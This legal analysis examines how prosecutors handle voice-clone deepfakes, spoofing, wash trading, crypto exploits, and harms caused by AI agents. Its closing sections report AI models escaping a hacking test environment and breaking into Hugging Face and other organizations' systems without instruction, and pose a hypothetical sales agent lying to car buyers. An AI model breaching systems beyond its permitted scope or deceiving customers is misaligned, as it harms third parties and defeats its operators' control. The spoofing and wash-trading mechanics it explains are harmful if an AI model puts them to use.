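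Prosecutors could also consider identity theft. The statute defines a means of identification to include numbers that identify a specific phone account, and the number Kramer displayed belonged to a real person. Using it in connection with a violation of federal law arguably fits section 1028(a)(7). Nobody appears to have tried this theory, but it avoids any argument over whether a cloned voice is a voice print.

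Prosecutors have also used an old civil rights law that makes it a crime to conspire to deprive others of rights such as voting. In 2023 a jury convicted Douglass Mackey under it for posting fake advertisements during the 2016 election that told Hillary Clinton's supporters they could vote by text message. The Second Circuit overturned the conviction in July 2025 because prosecutors had not proved that Mackey knowingly joined an agreement with others. Kramer would have been even harder to convict under this law, since the magician who made the recording has said he didn't know how Kramer planned to use it.

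A civil case against Kramer succeeded. The League of Women Voters and three voters who had received the calls sued him. In the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Report and Recommendation* (2025), a magistrate judge found him liable under the Voting Rights Act, federal robocall law and two state laws on political calls. One state law forbids misrepresenting where a call about a candidate comes from, so that claim didn't depend on whether Biden was officially running. The three voters had recognized the call as fake and voted anyway, but the judge still recommended $7,500 for each of them. The acquittal didn't block these claims because they arose under different statutes with a lower standard of proof.

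Kramer never responded to the lawsuit, so the court treated the facts alleged against him as true. The judge also assumed, without deciding, that private citizens can sue under the relevant part of the Voting Rights Act, a question on which courts disagree. The court entered judgment against Kramer on November 21, 2025. According to Free Speech For People, whose lawyers represented the plaintiffs, it also banned him from running similar schemes. Insurance Journal's *Political Consultant Whose AI Robocalls Mimicked Biden Defies Court Order* (2025) reports that Kramer refused to pay the $22,500, pointing out that a jury had already acquitted him.

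He has also refused to pay the FCC fine. Under the Supreme Court's ruling in *FCC v. AT&T, Inc* (2026), an FCC fine of this kind creates no duty to pay, though CyberScoop reported that he had 30 days to pay before the Justice Department would step in to collect. To collect, the department would have to sue within five years, which for Kramer means by about the end of September 2029, and prove the case to a jury from the beginning. Another jury might be no more sympathetic to the government than the one in Belknap County, although the false phone number would be a simpler issue to try.

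Several laws covered Kramer's calls. But if he had cloned Biden's voice and displayed his own number, he would have avoided the caller ID law and the identity theft theory based on the phone number. Federal prosecutors would then have had very little to charge unless they could prove a conspiracy. This gap in coverage is fairly narrow and has little to do with AI, since Mackey did much the same thing with pictures and text.

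New Hampshire has since closed part of the gap. A law that took effect in 2025 makes it a felony to create or distribute a deepfake of an identifiable person in order to embarrass, defame or otherwise harm them. A prosecutor would not have to show that the person was a candidate. The law might not cover a flattering deepfake, or one meant to mislead voters without harming the person imitated.

In a Maryland voice-cloning case, prosecutors had to find an ordinary offense that happened to fit. In January 2024 a recording spread online in which the principal of Pikesville High School, near Baltimore, seemed to make racist and antisemitic remarks. The principal received threats, and police concluded that the school's athletic director, Dazhon Darien, had faked the recording with AI. In April 2025 Darien accepted a conviction for disrupting school activities while maintaining his innocence, and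 the court sentenced him to four months in jail. That offense was available only because the target worked at a school. An office manager targeted the same way might have had to rely on harassment or defamation law.

### Impersonating government officials

Later fakes have imitated sitting officials. In February 2025 scammers cloned the voice of Italy's defense minister, Guido Crosetto, and asked wealthy business people to help pay for the release of kidnapped journalists. Massimo Moratti, a former owner of the Inter Milan soccer club, sent nearly €1 million, which police later found and froze in a Dutch account. This was ordinary fraud under Italian law. That autumn Italy created a separate offense, punishable by one to five years in prison, of harming someone by spreading deceptive AI-made images or voices of them without their consent. Unlike fraud, it doesn't require a financial motive.

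No public charges appear to have followed two 2025 impersonations of senior American officials. That spring, someone posing as Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, contacted senators, governors and business leaders, some of whom heard a voice like hers. In June, an impostor posed as Secretary of State Marco Rubio and sent AI-generated messages to three foreign ministers, a governor and a member of Congress. The State Department thought the aim was to get information or access to accounts.

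One person who heard from the fake Wiles reportedly received a request for a cash transfer, which would be attempted wire fraud. The fake Rubio's messages are hard to charge as wire fraud, because secrets that help a foreign government or a prankster may not be property. Section 912 is a better option. It covers anyone who pretends to be a federal officer and either "acts as such" or uses the pretense to demand or obtain something of value. Someone who contacts foreign ministers as the secretary of state is probably acting as one, even without asking for money. The maximum sentence is three years.

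Section 912 would have been a poor fit for Kramer. His fake Biden urged people to skip a primary, something any politician could urge, and didn't claim to use the powers of the presidency.

### Robocall and impersonation rules

Two federal agencies also have civil rules that cover some uses of cloned voices. These rules matter most when a criminal case would be too small or too hard to prove.

The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 restricts calls that use "an artificial or prerecorded voice" without the recipient's consent. On February 8, 2024, less than three weeks after the New Hampshire calls, the FCC confirmed that AI-generated voices count as artificial. People who receive such calls can sue for $500 per call, or up to three times as much if the caller broke the law knowingly or willfully. They don't have to show that anyone lied, so the law also covers an honest sales call from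 an AI voice.

The ruling added little to the case against Kramer, whose message was a recording and so already counted as "prerecorded". It matters more for AI systems that hold live conversations. In June 2025, the Supreme Court decided that trial courts don't have to follow the FCC's reading of this law. Most judges would probably still agree with the FCC, because a synthetic voice is artificial in the ordinary sense of the word.

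The ruling has had a modest effect on fraud. No large FCC penalty appears to rest on it alone. Lingo Telecom's $1 million payment over the New Hampshire calls was for failing to verify caller ID information. The FCC was still developing further rules on AI calls when Donald Trump won the 2024 election, and by mid-2025 Ramer saw signs that it might loosen regulation instead. The National Consumers League's *Deepfakes, Chatbots, and Scams* (2025) urges enforcers to use the 1991 law against AI fraud, and private lawsuits are a plausible way to do that. Such lawsuits work best against companies with a known address, because a criminal who clones voices from abroad is unlikely to respond to one.

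The FTC's rule on impersonation took effect in April 2024. It forbids posing as a government body or a business, or as one of its officers or employees, in commercial dealings. The FTC can sue in federal court for refunds and for penalties of more than $50,000 per violation. The rule would cover the fake executives and lawyers in the New York indictment. It probably would not cover Kramer's calls, because they were political.

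The FTC brought roughly five cases under the rule in its first year, including some against companies that allegedly pretended to be affiliated with the Department of Education while selling student debt relief. None of the cases the FTC has publicized seems to depend on a cloned voice.

The rule covers posing as a business or government but not as a private individual, so it doesn't apply to a scammer who clones a grandson's voice. In February 2024 the FTC proposed extending the rule to individuals, citing AI deepfakes, but it does not appear to have adopted the change. It also asked whether to hold companies responsible for supplying tools that they know, or have reason to know, scammers are using for impersonation. That would go well beyond the wire fraud statute, under which a supplier generally has to intend to help the fraud.

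## Separating market manipulation from permitted automated trading

A trader can mislead people without saying anything, because other traders treat each order as a sign that somebody wants to buy or sell at that price. Automated trading programs send huge numbers of orders and cancel most of them, usually for legitimate reasons such as a change in the price. A prosecutor therefore has to show why one pattern of orders was deceptive when many similar patterns are lawful.

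US prosecutors have separated manipulation from permitted automated trading in futures markets, where Congress specifically banned spoofing (placing orders with the intent to cancel them), and in cases against firms that sold fake trading volume. They have had less success in two large cryptocurrency cases in which the software allowed the defendants to take the money. A jury convicted Avraham Eisenberg, but a judge overturned the verdict. In November 2026, another judge acquitted Anton and James Peraire-Bueno.

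### How spoofing works

Spoofing means misleading other traders by placing orders one intends to cancel. An exchange keeps an order book, a list of how many contracts people are offering to buy or sell at each price. Traders often take a large volume of buy orders as a sign that the price will rise.

Suppose that buyers are offering $100 a barrel for 30 oil contracts, each covering ten barrels, and sellers are asking $103 for another 30. A spoofer then works in two rounds:

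| | Before | Round one | Round two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofer's small order | None | Sell 10 at $102 | Buy 10 at $101 |
| Spoofer's large order | None | Buy 200 at $100 | Sell 200 at $103 |
| Total contracts people seem to want to buy | 30 | 230 | 40 |
| Total contracts people seem to want to sell | 30 | 40 | 230 |

In round one, other traders expect the price to rise and buy the spoofer's ten contracts at $102. The spoofer immediately cancels the order for 200. In round two, other traders expect the price to fall and sell the spoofer ten contracts at $101. The spoofer makes $100 (10 contracts × 10 barrels × $1) without any change in the supply of oil.

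Anyone could accept the large orders before the spoofer cancels them, but the spoofer's risk is small because the orders exist for only a fraction of a second and 30 real contracts at the same price are ahead of them in the queue.

Congress banned spoofing on futures exchanges in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. The law defines it as making a bid or an offer while intending to cancel it "before execution", meaning before anyone accepts it, according to Shearman's *Seventh Circuit Upholds First Spoofing Conviction Against High-Frequency Trader* (2017). A knowing violation carries up to ten years in prison. Prosecutors have to prove what the trader intended when placing the order, but not that the price moved or that anyone lost money. The rule doesn't cover stocks or most cryptocurrency exchanges, where prosecutors have to use older laws on fraud and manipulation.

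### Coscia's two programs

In 2015 a Chicago jury convicted Michael Coscia, the founder of Panther Energy Trading, in the first criminal case under the spoofing rule. He had used two programs, Flash Trader and Quote Trader, to repeat a cycle like the one above tens of thousands of times in 2011. According to Midpage's *United States v. Michael Coscia* (2017), the programs placed more than 450,000 large orders in about ten weeks and earned him about $1.4 million, or roughly $3 per large order. The scheme was worthwhile only because software could run it so quickly.

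Coscia argued that his large orders were real because anyone could have accepted them. Prosecutors answered with evidence about how his programs worked. The programmer who wrote them testified that Coscia wanted the large orders to act "like a decoy" and "pump the market", as Willkie's *Spoofing Conviction Upheld* (2017) recounts. The code supported this account, since it cancelled a large order after a set number of milliseconds, when another trader accepted part of it, or when the small order on the other side had gone through.

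Trading records supported the same conclusion. On the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, other traders filled about 36% of Coscia's small orders and 0.08% of his large ones. While he was using the programs, he made 96% of all cancellations of Brent oil futures on another exchange. His average order was about 16 times the size of his average trade, compared with 0.9 to 2.6 times for other traders.

Coscia appealed, arguing among other things that the spoofing rule was too vague to tell traders what it forbade. Traders place many lawful orders with a plan to cancel them. A fill-or-kill order, for instance, is canceled unless the exchange can fill all of it at once. The Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the conviction in *USA v. Michael Coscia* (2017). According to Davis Polk's *Spoofing Rule Governing Commodities Trading Survives Constitutional Vagueness Challenge*, the judges reasoned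 that lawful traders cancel only if some later event occurs, while a spoofer never wants the order to go through.

That distinction is a little too simple, because Coscia's programs also waited for later events before cancelling. His intent showed in which events triggered the cancellations. The judges found that he had designed the program to cancel large orders whenever they risked being filled, and an honest trader has no reason to cancel an order because someone has started to accept it.

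The jury also convicted Coscia of commodities fraud under section 1348 of the federal criminal code, which carries up to 25 years in prison. He argued that orders anyone could accept were not deceptive. The appeal judges disagreed, because he had meant to cancel the orders when he placed them. He received a three-year sentence. In 2022 the same court applied similar reasoning to two former Deutsche Bank traders, James Vorley and Cedric Chanu, whom a jury had convicted of wire fraud for spoofing by hand. The judges accepted that an order can carry an implied false statement about the trader's intentions. Prosecutors could therefore have charged most spoofing as fraud even if Congress had never specifically banned it, though the ban spares them from arguing over whether an order implies a statement.

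Using software probably made Coscia easier to convict. When people spoof by hand, jurors have to infer their intent from a series of clicks. In 2018 a Connecticut jury acquitted Andre Flotron, a former UBS trader whom prosecutors had accused of spoofing by hand in precious metals. Coscia had to explain his plan to a programmer, who turned it into code. A trading system that learned to spoof without anyone asking it to would leave no such evidence.

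European law relies less on intent. The EU's Market Abuse Regulation, which the UK kept in its own version after Brexit, treats an order as manipulation if it gives, or is likely to give, a false signal about supply, demand or price. The regulation explicitly covers algorithmic trading. Regulators can fine a trader for breaking it without proving intent, although criminal cases generally still require that proof. In 2013, under earlier rules, Britain's financial regulator fined Coscia about $900,000 for the same trading, more than two years before the American jury heard his case.

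### Bots that trade with themselves

Wash trading means trading with oneself to create a false appearance of demand. A bot might control two cryptocurrency wallets and sell 1,000 tokens from one to the other at $1 each, then sell them back. If it does this 500 times in a day, public records show $1 million of trading, although the same person still owns the same tokens and money, less transaction fees. The token looks popular, which attracts buyers and can help it get listed on a larger exchange.

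Lawful firms called market makers also use bots to trade a lot. A market maker offers both to buy and to sell, takes a small profit from the difference between the two prices, and makes it easier for everyone else to trade. Unlike a wash trader's bots, which trade with each other, a market maker's bots trade with other people.

In October 2024, federal prosecutors in Boston announced charges against 18 people and companies over fake cryptocurrency trading. Four of the companies, including Gotbit and CLS Global, described themselves as market makers. Gotbit charged clients monthly fees to inflate the trading volume and prices of their tokens between 2018 and 2024, according to Investment Executive. The US Securities and Exchange Commission alleged that there was "often little or no genuine interest" in these tokens. The Justice Department alleged that Gotbit's founder, Aleksei Andriunin, described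 writing code to wash trade in an interview in 2019.

The FBI caught CLS Global by creating a fake company with its own token, called NexFundAI, and listing the token on Uniswap, a cryptocurrency exchange that runs on software. CLS Global agreed to trade the token. On a video call, an employee explained that the firm used an automated tool to trade between wallets it controlled. According to BitDegree, the employee said, "I know that it's wash trading," and added that some people might not be happy about it.

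Because of the recording, prosecutors didn't have to infer CLS Global's intentions from its trades. They also didn't need a victim, because wire fraud covers schemes that fail. An undercover agent can't count as a member of a conspiracy, since the agent never means to commit the crime, but the firm's employees could conspire with each other.

Prosecutors still had to identify a lie, and the clients who paid for the wash trades knew the trades were fake. The people deceived were investors, who would take the volume as a sign that many separate people were buying and selling. Smith's fake streams misled in the same way, by making bots look like listeners. Smith collected money directly from the companies he misled, whereas Gotbit earned fees from clients who hoped to sell tokens to the people it misled. That difference doesn't protect Gotbit, because someone who knowingly helps a fraud is guilty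 even if another person collects the victims' money.

CLS Global pleaded guilty to wire fraud and to conspiracy to commit market manipulation and wire fraud. The court ordered it to pay $428,059 and barred it from US cryptocurrency markets during three years of probation, according to the Justice Department's *Cryptocurrency Financial Services Firm Sentenced for Cryptocurrency "Wash Trading"*. Gotbit and Andriunin pleaded guilty to the same kinds of charges in March 2025. Gotbit gave up about $23 million in cryptocurrency and had to close.

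Prosecutors had agreed to recommend no more than two years in prison for Andriunin. The Justice Department's *Cryptocurrency Financial Services Firm “Gotbit” and Founder Sentenced for Market Manipulation* reports that he received eight months, followed by a year of supervised release. Portuguese police had arrested him in October 2024, about eight months before the sentencing, so he probably had little time left to serve.

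Because these defendants pleaded guilty, no court had to rule on whether the tokens were securities. The 1934 federal ban on wash trading covers only securities, such as shares and bonds, and whether a particular token is one has been litigated for years. In April 2025 the Justice Department told prosecutors to avoid charges that would require a court to settle that question if another charge, such as wire fraud, was available. The wire fraud statute isn't limited to securities, so it covers fake volume in any kind of token if prosecutors can show that the purpose was to get investors' money.

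### Eisenberg and the borrow button

Mango Markets was an exchange and lender that ran on smart contracts, programs that carry out blockchain transactions without human approval. Customers could borrow cryptocurrency against the value of their holdings. On October 11, 2022, Eisenberg used the platform to take about $110 million, most of which belonged to other customers.

1. He opened two accounts with about $5 million in each and had one sell the other a huge number of contracts on MNGO, Mango's own token. The buyer's account would gain if MNGO rose, and the seller's account would lose the same amount.
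2. He bought MNGO heavily on the other exchanges from which Mango's software took its prices. The token had been worth about 4 cents. Because the contracts covered more than 400 million tokens, every 10-cent rise added more than $40 million to the first account's paper profit.
3. He borrowed against that profit until he had withdrawn about $110 million in other cryptocurrencies. The price of MNGO then collapsed, which left Mango with almost worthless security for the loans.

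Eisenberg soon identified himself and described the trades as "legal open market actions, using the protocol as designed". He returned about $67 million under a deal that Mango's token holders approved. Prosecutors in New York still charged him with commodities fraud, commodities manipulation and wire fraud. At trial they told jurors, "The more he pumped, the more he could steal," according to Blockworks' *Mango Markets crypto trader seeks acquittal or new trial*. In April 2024 the jury convicted him on all three counts, in what the Justice Department called its first case of open-market manipulation in cryptocurrency.

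On May 23, 2025, Judge Arun Subramanian overturned the verdict for two reasons. He vacated the two commodities convictions because prosecutors had brought the case in the wrong district. The Constitution requires the trial to be held where the crime took place. Eisenberg had traded from Puerto Rico, and the judge found too little to connect the crimes to the Southern District of New York.

A venue error doesn't establish the defendant's innocence, and the Supreme Court held in *Smith v. United States* (2023) that the usual remedy is a retrial in a proper district. Bloomberg Law's *Crypto Trader's Convictions Vacated in Mango Markets Fraud Case* (2025) notes that the Justice Department therefore had to decide whether to pursue the two counts again.

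Subramanian also acquitted Eisenberg of wire fraud because he found no evidence that Eisenberg had told Mango anything false. Prosecutors had argued that by pressing "borrow", Eisenberg implied that he would repay and that his collateral was valuable. The judge replied that Mango had no terms of service and never asked users to promise repayment. "There was just the word 'borrow,'" he wrote. Mango's software valued the collateral automatically, so Eisenberg had not needed to say what it was worth.

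The ruling on repayment depends on facts about one unusual lender. A bank customer who signs a loan agreement with no plan to repay has lied. The ruling on collateral is more debatable. Eisenberg had paid the high prices that Mango's software recorded, so the figures were accurate, but he had created those prices himself and nobody else would pay them an hour later.

Laws against manipulation exist to stop people from creating misleading prices, and the judge treated that conduct differently from the loan. He considered what Mango's software allowed when he assessed the loan, but WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025) explains that he judged Eisenberg's purchases on other exchanges by their effect on the wider market instead. So a trader who pushes up a price in one place to exploit software in another can still face manipulation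 charges for pushing up the price.

Prosecutors appealed in a brief dated December 22, 2025, according to DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg*. They argued that the ordinary meaning of "borrow" includes an intention to repay, and that the judge had overlooked Mango's user guide, which told borrowers to pay interest and keep enough collateral until they repaid. The appeals court does not appear to have ruled by early December 2026. Eisenberg is serving a separate four-year sentence for possessing child sexual abuse material, which investigators found after his arrest.

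The appeal judges may find the user guide persuasive, because jurors could reasonably have read it as setting the terms of a loan. But a guide is weaker evidence than a contract, especially if nobody can show that Eisenberg read or accepted it.

### The Peraire-Bueno brothers and the trading bots

The brothers, both graduates of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, took about $25 million from people who ran trading bots on Ethereum, one of the largest cryptocurrency networks. Nobody disputes that they planned the trade for months and that it took 12 seconds, but there is disagreement over whether they lied.

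Ethereum adds a new block of transactions about every 12 seconds. Computers called validators take turns adding the blocks, and anyone who puts up enough cryptocurrency can run one. Many pending transactions are public before they enter a block, which lets bots profit from them. If a bot detects that someone is about to buy a token, it can buy first, wait for the other purchase to push up the price, and sell at once. Traders call this a sandwich, and the other buyer pays more than they otherwise would.

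A sandwich bot takes little risk as long as its purchase and its sale go into the same block in the right order. Most validators get blocks through software called MEV-Boost, which keeps the contents hidden until the validator has committed to publishing the block unchanged. In April 2023, according to prosecutors, the brothers broke that arrangement:

1. They set up 16 validators and waited for one of them to get a turn.
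2. They submitted eight bait transactions that looked like purchases of rarely traded tokens. Other people's bots responded by preparing to spend about $25 million on the same tokens and sell them immediately.
3. They sent MEV-Boost a signature that appeared to commit their validator to the block but was invalid. Because of a bug, the software revealed the contents anyway.
4. They rewrote the block. The bots still bought the tokens, but the brothers were now selling them instead of buying, and the bots' owners were left with tokens that were almost worthless.

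Prosecutors charged the brothers with wire fraud and related offenses in May 2024. According to Unchained, they called the trade a "bait and switch" by people posing as legitimate validators, while the defense compared it to "stealing a base in baseball". The evidence included the brothers' internet searches for crypto lawyers and the time limit on money laundering charges.

The brothers asked for dismissal in December 2024, and Judge Jessica Clarke let the case go to trial the following year. The lawyers argued over whether a conviction required the brothers to know that they were breaking the law. Bloomberg Law's *MIT Grad Brothers Fraud Jury Unable to Reach a Verdict* (2025) reports that the jurors could not agree after a three-week trial and three days of deliberation. Some jurors cried and many had not slept, according to DL News. Clarke declared a mistrial on November 7, 2025.

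On November 16, 2026, Clarke acquitted both brothers. She ruled that prosecutors had not shown a material misrepresentation, and so could not prove wire fraud. According to The Jerusalem Post's *US judge acquits MIT-educated brothers in $25 million cryptocurrency heist case*, she wrote that the trades "were not placed on a regulated market with rules prohibiting this conduct". She also said the question was not whether the brothers had behaved morally, or even whether they had committed uncharged crimes.

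Judge Clarke's acquittal of the Peraire-Bueno brothers is harder to challenge than Judge Subramanian's acquittal of Eisenberg. A jury had already found Eisenberg guilty, so an appeal court that disagreed with the judge could restore the verdict. The Peraire-Bueno jury never reached a verdict, so overturning the acquittal would mean a second trial. The Supreme Court held in 1977 that the constitutional ban on trying someone twice for the same offense rules out an appeal in that situation. Clarke's decision is therefore almost certainly final for the brothers, although other judges don't have to follow it.

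### Does following the code deceive anyone?

The cases in this section tested different statutes, and only one produced a ruling from an appeals court:

| Case | Statutes tested | Position in early December 2026 | What the result decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coscia | The 2010 spoofing rule and commodities fraud | Conviction upheld in 2017 | An order that anyone can accept is deceptive if the trader always meant to cancel it |
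| CLS Global and Gotbit | Wire fraud, and conspiracy to commit it and market manipulation | Guilty pleas and sentences in 2025 | Nothing binding, because nobody contested the charges |
| Eisenberg | Commodities fraud, commodities manipulation and wire fraud | Two convictions vacated, one acquittal, government appeal filed | New York was the wrong place for the commodities counts; pressing "borrow" on Mango was not a false promise |
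| Peraire-Bueno | Wire fraud and related charges | Acquitted in November 2026 | Prosecutors had not proved a material falsehood |

Trading can be illegal even when the software permits it. The exchanges' computers accepted every order that Coscia placed and every cancellation, but he went to prison because Congress had forbidden what he was doing. His case shows that "code is law", which some cryptocurrency users say to mean that anything the software permits is allowed, is wrong as a general claim.

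The defense lawyers made a narrower and much better argument, that a person who follows the software's rules deceives nobody. A smart contract's rules are public in advance, and people who put money into it agree to accept whatever those rules produce. A borrower can mislead a human lender by lying, because the lender has to form an opinion about the borrower, but Mango's software only looked up a price. On this view, the victims lost money because someone had written bad rules, a risk they chose to take.

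The brothers also argued that they lacked fair warning. Ethereum's technical documents describe how an "honest" validator behaves, and prosecutors treated that description as an implicit promise by each validator to everyone else. Coin Center (2025), a group that advocates for cryptocurrency users, filed a brief against this theory during the trial, and the DeFi Education Fund (2025) supported the brothers' request for an acquittal. If the theory were correct, people who write technical manuals could unintentionally turn departures from them into federal crimes. Many sandwich traders would also have reason to worry, since their business depends on exploiting the order of other people's transactions.

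The government replied in Eisenberg's case that the software was not special. Banks use programs to approve loans, and a borrower who gives such a program false figures still commits fraud. Prosecutors wrote that Mango's code was also "controlled by humans who could change or pause the platform", and people stepped in after Eisenberg took the money. They added that courts regularly uphold fraud convictions based on promises that appear in no contract.

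The government is probably right that lying to a computer can be fraud, for the same reason as in Smith's case, but that doesn't show that Eisenberg or the brothers lied. Eisenberg made no false statement like that of a loan applicant who types a false income into a bank's website.

Prosecutors had a stronger case against the brothers, who sent a signature that looked like a commitment but wasn't one. Whether that signature was a false statement or just an invalid input is a close question. A person who writes a check on an account they know is empty can be guilty of fraud, but in *Williams v. United States* (1982) the Supreme Court held that a check is not itself a "false statement", because writing one makes no claim about the balance. Congress had to rewrite the bank fraud laws in response. A court could reasonably treat an invalid signature the same way.

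Prior agreements make a big difference. One of Smith's distributors had defined a stream in writing as genuine listening, so Smith made a false representation when he used bots to play songs. Mango had no terms of service, and Clarke found no market rule against what the brothers did. An exchange can gain some protection under fraud law by publishing clear terms and requiring users to accept them. That may not appeal to people who chose these platforms because they have no central operator.

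Prosecutors could also rely less on wire fraud. In December 2023 Shakeeb Ahmed, a security engineer, pleaded guilty to computer fraud under the CFAA for feeding false price data to one smart contract and exploiting a flaw in another. He received three years in prison. In February 2025 prosecutors in Brooklyn charged Andean Medjedovic, a Canadian, with wire fraud and damaging computers over about $65 million taken from two cryptocurrency platforms. He had not been arrested when they announced the charges.

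A hacking charge would have fit the brothers' conduct better than Eisenberg's. Mango was open to everyone, so Eisenberg bypassed no access restriction. MEV-Boost was supposed to keep a block's contents hidden until a validator had committed to it, and a court could compare that to a locked folder. Prosecutors would have had to persuade a judge that using an invalid signature to exploit a bug and see the contents was unauthorized access, but whether access was authorized is at least a question under the statute.

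## Proving intent when software chose the act

Most of the convictions described so far rested on what a person wrote, said or designed, such as Smith's emails, a CLS Global employee's recorded admission and Coscia's instructions to his programmer. The software carried out a human plan, and prosecutors used that plan to prove intent.

An AI agent can do harm that no human planned. Its operator might give it a lawful goal, such as selling cars or earning a return on investments, and along the way the agent might lie to a customer, break into a computer or push up a price. There may be real victims and a clear record of what the agent did, but no human who wanted it to happen. Something like this occurred in July 2026, when several of OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and, without being told to, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company.

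### What each rule requires

Most ordinary criminal statutes require a defendant to act "knowingly", according to a guide to criminal liability and generative AI from Just Security, a law and policy website. That means being aware of the facts that make the conduct criminal, even without knowing that it is illegal. Wire fraud also requires a purpose to cheat someone. Recklessness, a lower standard, means ignoring a serious risk that is either known or too obvious to miss.

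| Rule | State of mind required | Can it apply if nobody intended the act? |
|---|---|---|
| Wire fraud | Intent to defraud | No |
| Spoofing rule for futures | Intent, when placing an order, to cancel it before anyone accepts it | No |
| CFAA access offenses | Intentional access without authorization | No, although the resulting damage can be unintended |
| Civil market-fraud rules for securities and commodities | Recklessness is enough | Yes, if the operator ignored an obvious danger |
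| Section 5 of the FTC Act, on deceptive business practices | None | Yes |

The civil market-fraud rules could cover someone who deploys an untested trading agent and ignores repeated alerts about its orders. They would work better than the spoofing rule, because the federal futures regulator has said that spoofing requires more than recklessness even in a civil case.

Section 5 of the FTC Act is the easiest to apply. The FTC asks whether a statement would mislead a reasonable consumer about something that affects their choice, so it doesn't matter whether a person or a program wrote it. But a first violation usually leads only to an order to stop, and in 2021 the Supreme Court took away the agency's main way of getting refunds for victims.

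Some financial rules also punish poor controls. In 2012 faulty software at Knight Capital, a US trading firm, sent more than four million unintended orders in about 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. The following year the Securities and Exchange Commission fined Knight $12 million for inadequate safeguards, without needing to show that anyone meant to send the orders.

### A car dealer and her agent

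Suppose a dealer sells used cars online through her own company. She has told an AI agent to sell every car within 30 days, and it writes the ads, answers questions and takes payment. The agent assures 40 buyers that their cars have never been in a crash, although repair records it can read show that they have. Each buyer pays about $2,000 too much, so the company gains about $80,000.

If the dealer told the agent to deny any crashes, she has committed ordinary wire fraud, because she planned the lie, wanted the money and caused the messages to go out. She can't blame the agent, because of the innocent-agent doctrine. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) illustrates the doctrine with an old English case in which Saunders gave his wife a poisoned apple. She ate some and, not knowing about the poison, gave the rest to their child, who died. The court convicted Saunders of murdering the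 child. US federal law has a similar rule for anyone who "willfully causes" another to commit the criminal act. Software is a simpler case than the wife because a court doesn't have to determine what it knew.

The dealer's company is guilty too. Under a rule from a 1909 Supreme Court case, a company is responsible for crimes its employees commit in the course of their work and at least partly for its benefit.

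The case is less clear if the dealer finds out later. Suppose an angry buyer sends her a repair invoice, and she looks through the agent's conversations, finds the same false assurance in ten of them and leaves the agent running. She isn't guilty of fraud over the earlier sales, although she may owe those buyers money. For later sales, a jury could easily infer that she wanted the lies to continue, because she knew about them, could have stopped them and kept taking the payments. The innocent-agent doctrine applies from then on, since she is knowingly using the agent to deceive people.

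The dealer might instead avoid learning what her agent did. Under *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB*, a 2011 Supreme Court patent case, a defendant is willfully blind if she believes that a fact is highly probable and takes deliberate steps to avoid learning it. If the dealer gets the invoice and then switches off the agent's conversation logs, she probably meets both conditions. If she was just too busy to read the logs, she was careless, which is not enough. Willful blindness establishes only knowledge, so the jury would still have to find that she meant to cheat buyers.

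An employee's knowledge can also make the company guilty. If a sales manager discovers the lies and keeps quiet to earn a bonus, prosecutors can charge the company even though its owner knows nothing.

If nobody at the company ever learns what the software did, there is no fraud to prosecute. The innocent-agent doctrine doesn't apply, because it holds a guilty person responsible for what an innocent one does, and here nobody is guilty. The company's liability also depends on a human employee's crime. Some courts combine what different employees knew, but that can't create an intent to cheat that none of them had.

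English law reaches the same result in a different way. Since September 2025, a large organization can be guilty of failing to prevent fraud by someone who works for it or acts on its behalf, unless it had reasonable precautions in place. Prosecutors don't have to show that its directors knew about the fraud, but they must show that a person, not software, committed it.

The buyers still have civil remedies. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a customer about C$812 because the chatbot on its website had given him wrong information about discounted fares for bereaved travelers. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026, *Law at the Speed of AI*). A buyer of one of the dealer's cars could make a similar claim. So the gap in this last situation is in criminal law, and it matters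 most when the victims can't find the company or can't afford to sue it.

### Break-ins that nobody ordered

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with some safeguards reduced, in an environment whose only link to the outside world was a piece of third-party software. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) reports that the models found a flaw in that software on July 9, 2026, and two days later entered the systems of Hugging Face, which they were not supposed to hack. Hugging Face reported about 17,000 actions. Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three organizations, two of which hadn't noticed. It had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left some test environments connected.

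The law firms Alston & Bird (2026) and Mishcon de Reya agree that the CFAA would probably cover conduct like this if a human had done it. But no human chose to enter these systems, and Cohen and colleagues point out that no court has decided how to measure intent when an AI system causes the intrusion.

Cohen and colleagues see a way around this in section 1030(a)(5)(B), which covers someone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorization and "recklessly causes damage". They suggest it could be reckless to turn off safeguards on a model built to exploit software flaws while leaving it able to reach the internet.

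The trouble with this theory is that recklessness in that section applies only to the damage, and the access still has to be intentional. Cohen and colleagues also rely on the case of Robert Morris, a graduate student who in 1988 released a program that copied itself from computer to computer and crashed many of them. Morris hadn't meant to crash anything, but he had meant the program to enter computers he had no permission to use, and an appeals court upheld his conviction on that basis in 1991. His case would help prosecutors against a person who sends an agent to break into one company and finds that it has broken into fifty, but it would help them less against a company that wanted its models to attack only test targets.

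A prosecutor could reply that a company intends unauthorized access in general when it asks software to break into things and fails to confine it. That argument might persuade a court if the company knew the software was likely to escape. Cohen and colleagues advise companies to document each decision to reduce safeguards, because a written risk assessment can be a defense to recklessness. The same document could also help prosecutors if it shows that someone predicted the escape and went ahead.

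California chose a civil case, which avoids the question of who intended the access. On November 16, 2026, its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, alleging that the company had endangered the public by developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards and had misled people about safety. Boone (*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026) reports that Bonta calls the company a "public nuisance" and wants a judge to make it change its practices and give up the resulting profits. Smalley (*California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, 2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI replied that every major AI lab has identified the same problem, and that it has strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports.

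Bonta's claims concern what OpenAI's managers decided and said, so he can win without proving that anyone wanted to enter Hugging Face's systems. In the UK, the law firm Mishcon de Reya asks whether recklessly or negligently releasing a system that can cause serious harm online should be an offense. The Computer Misuse Act 1990 doesn't clearly cover such a release, because its main offenses require the defendant to know that the access or act was unauthorized.

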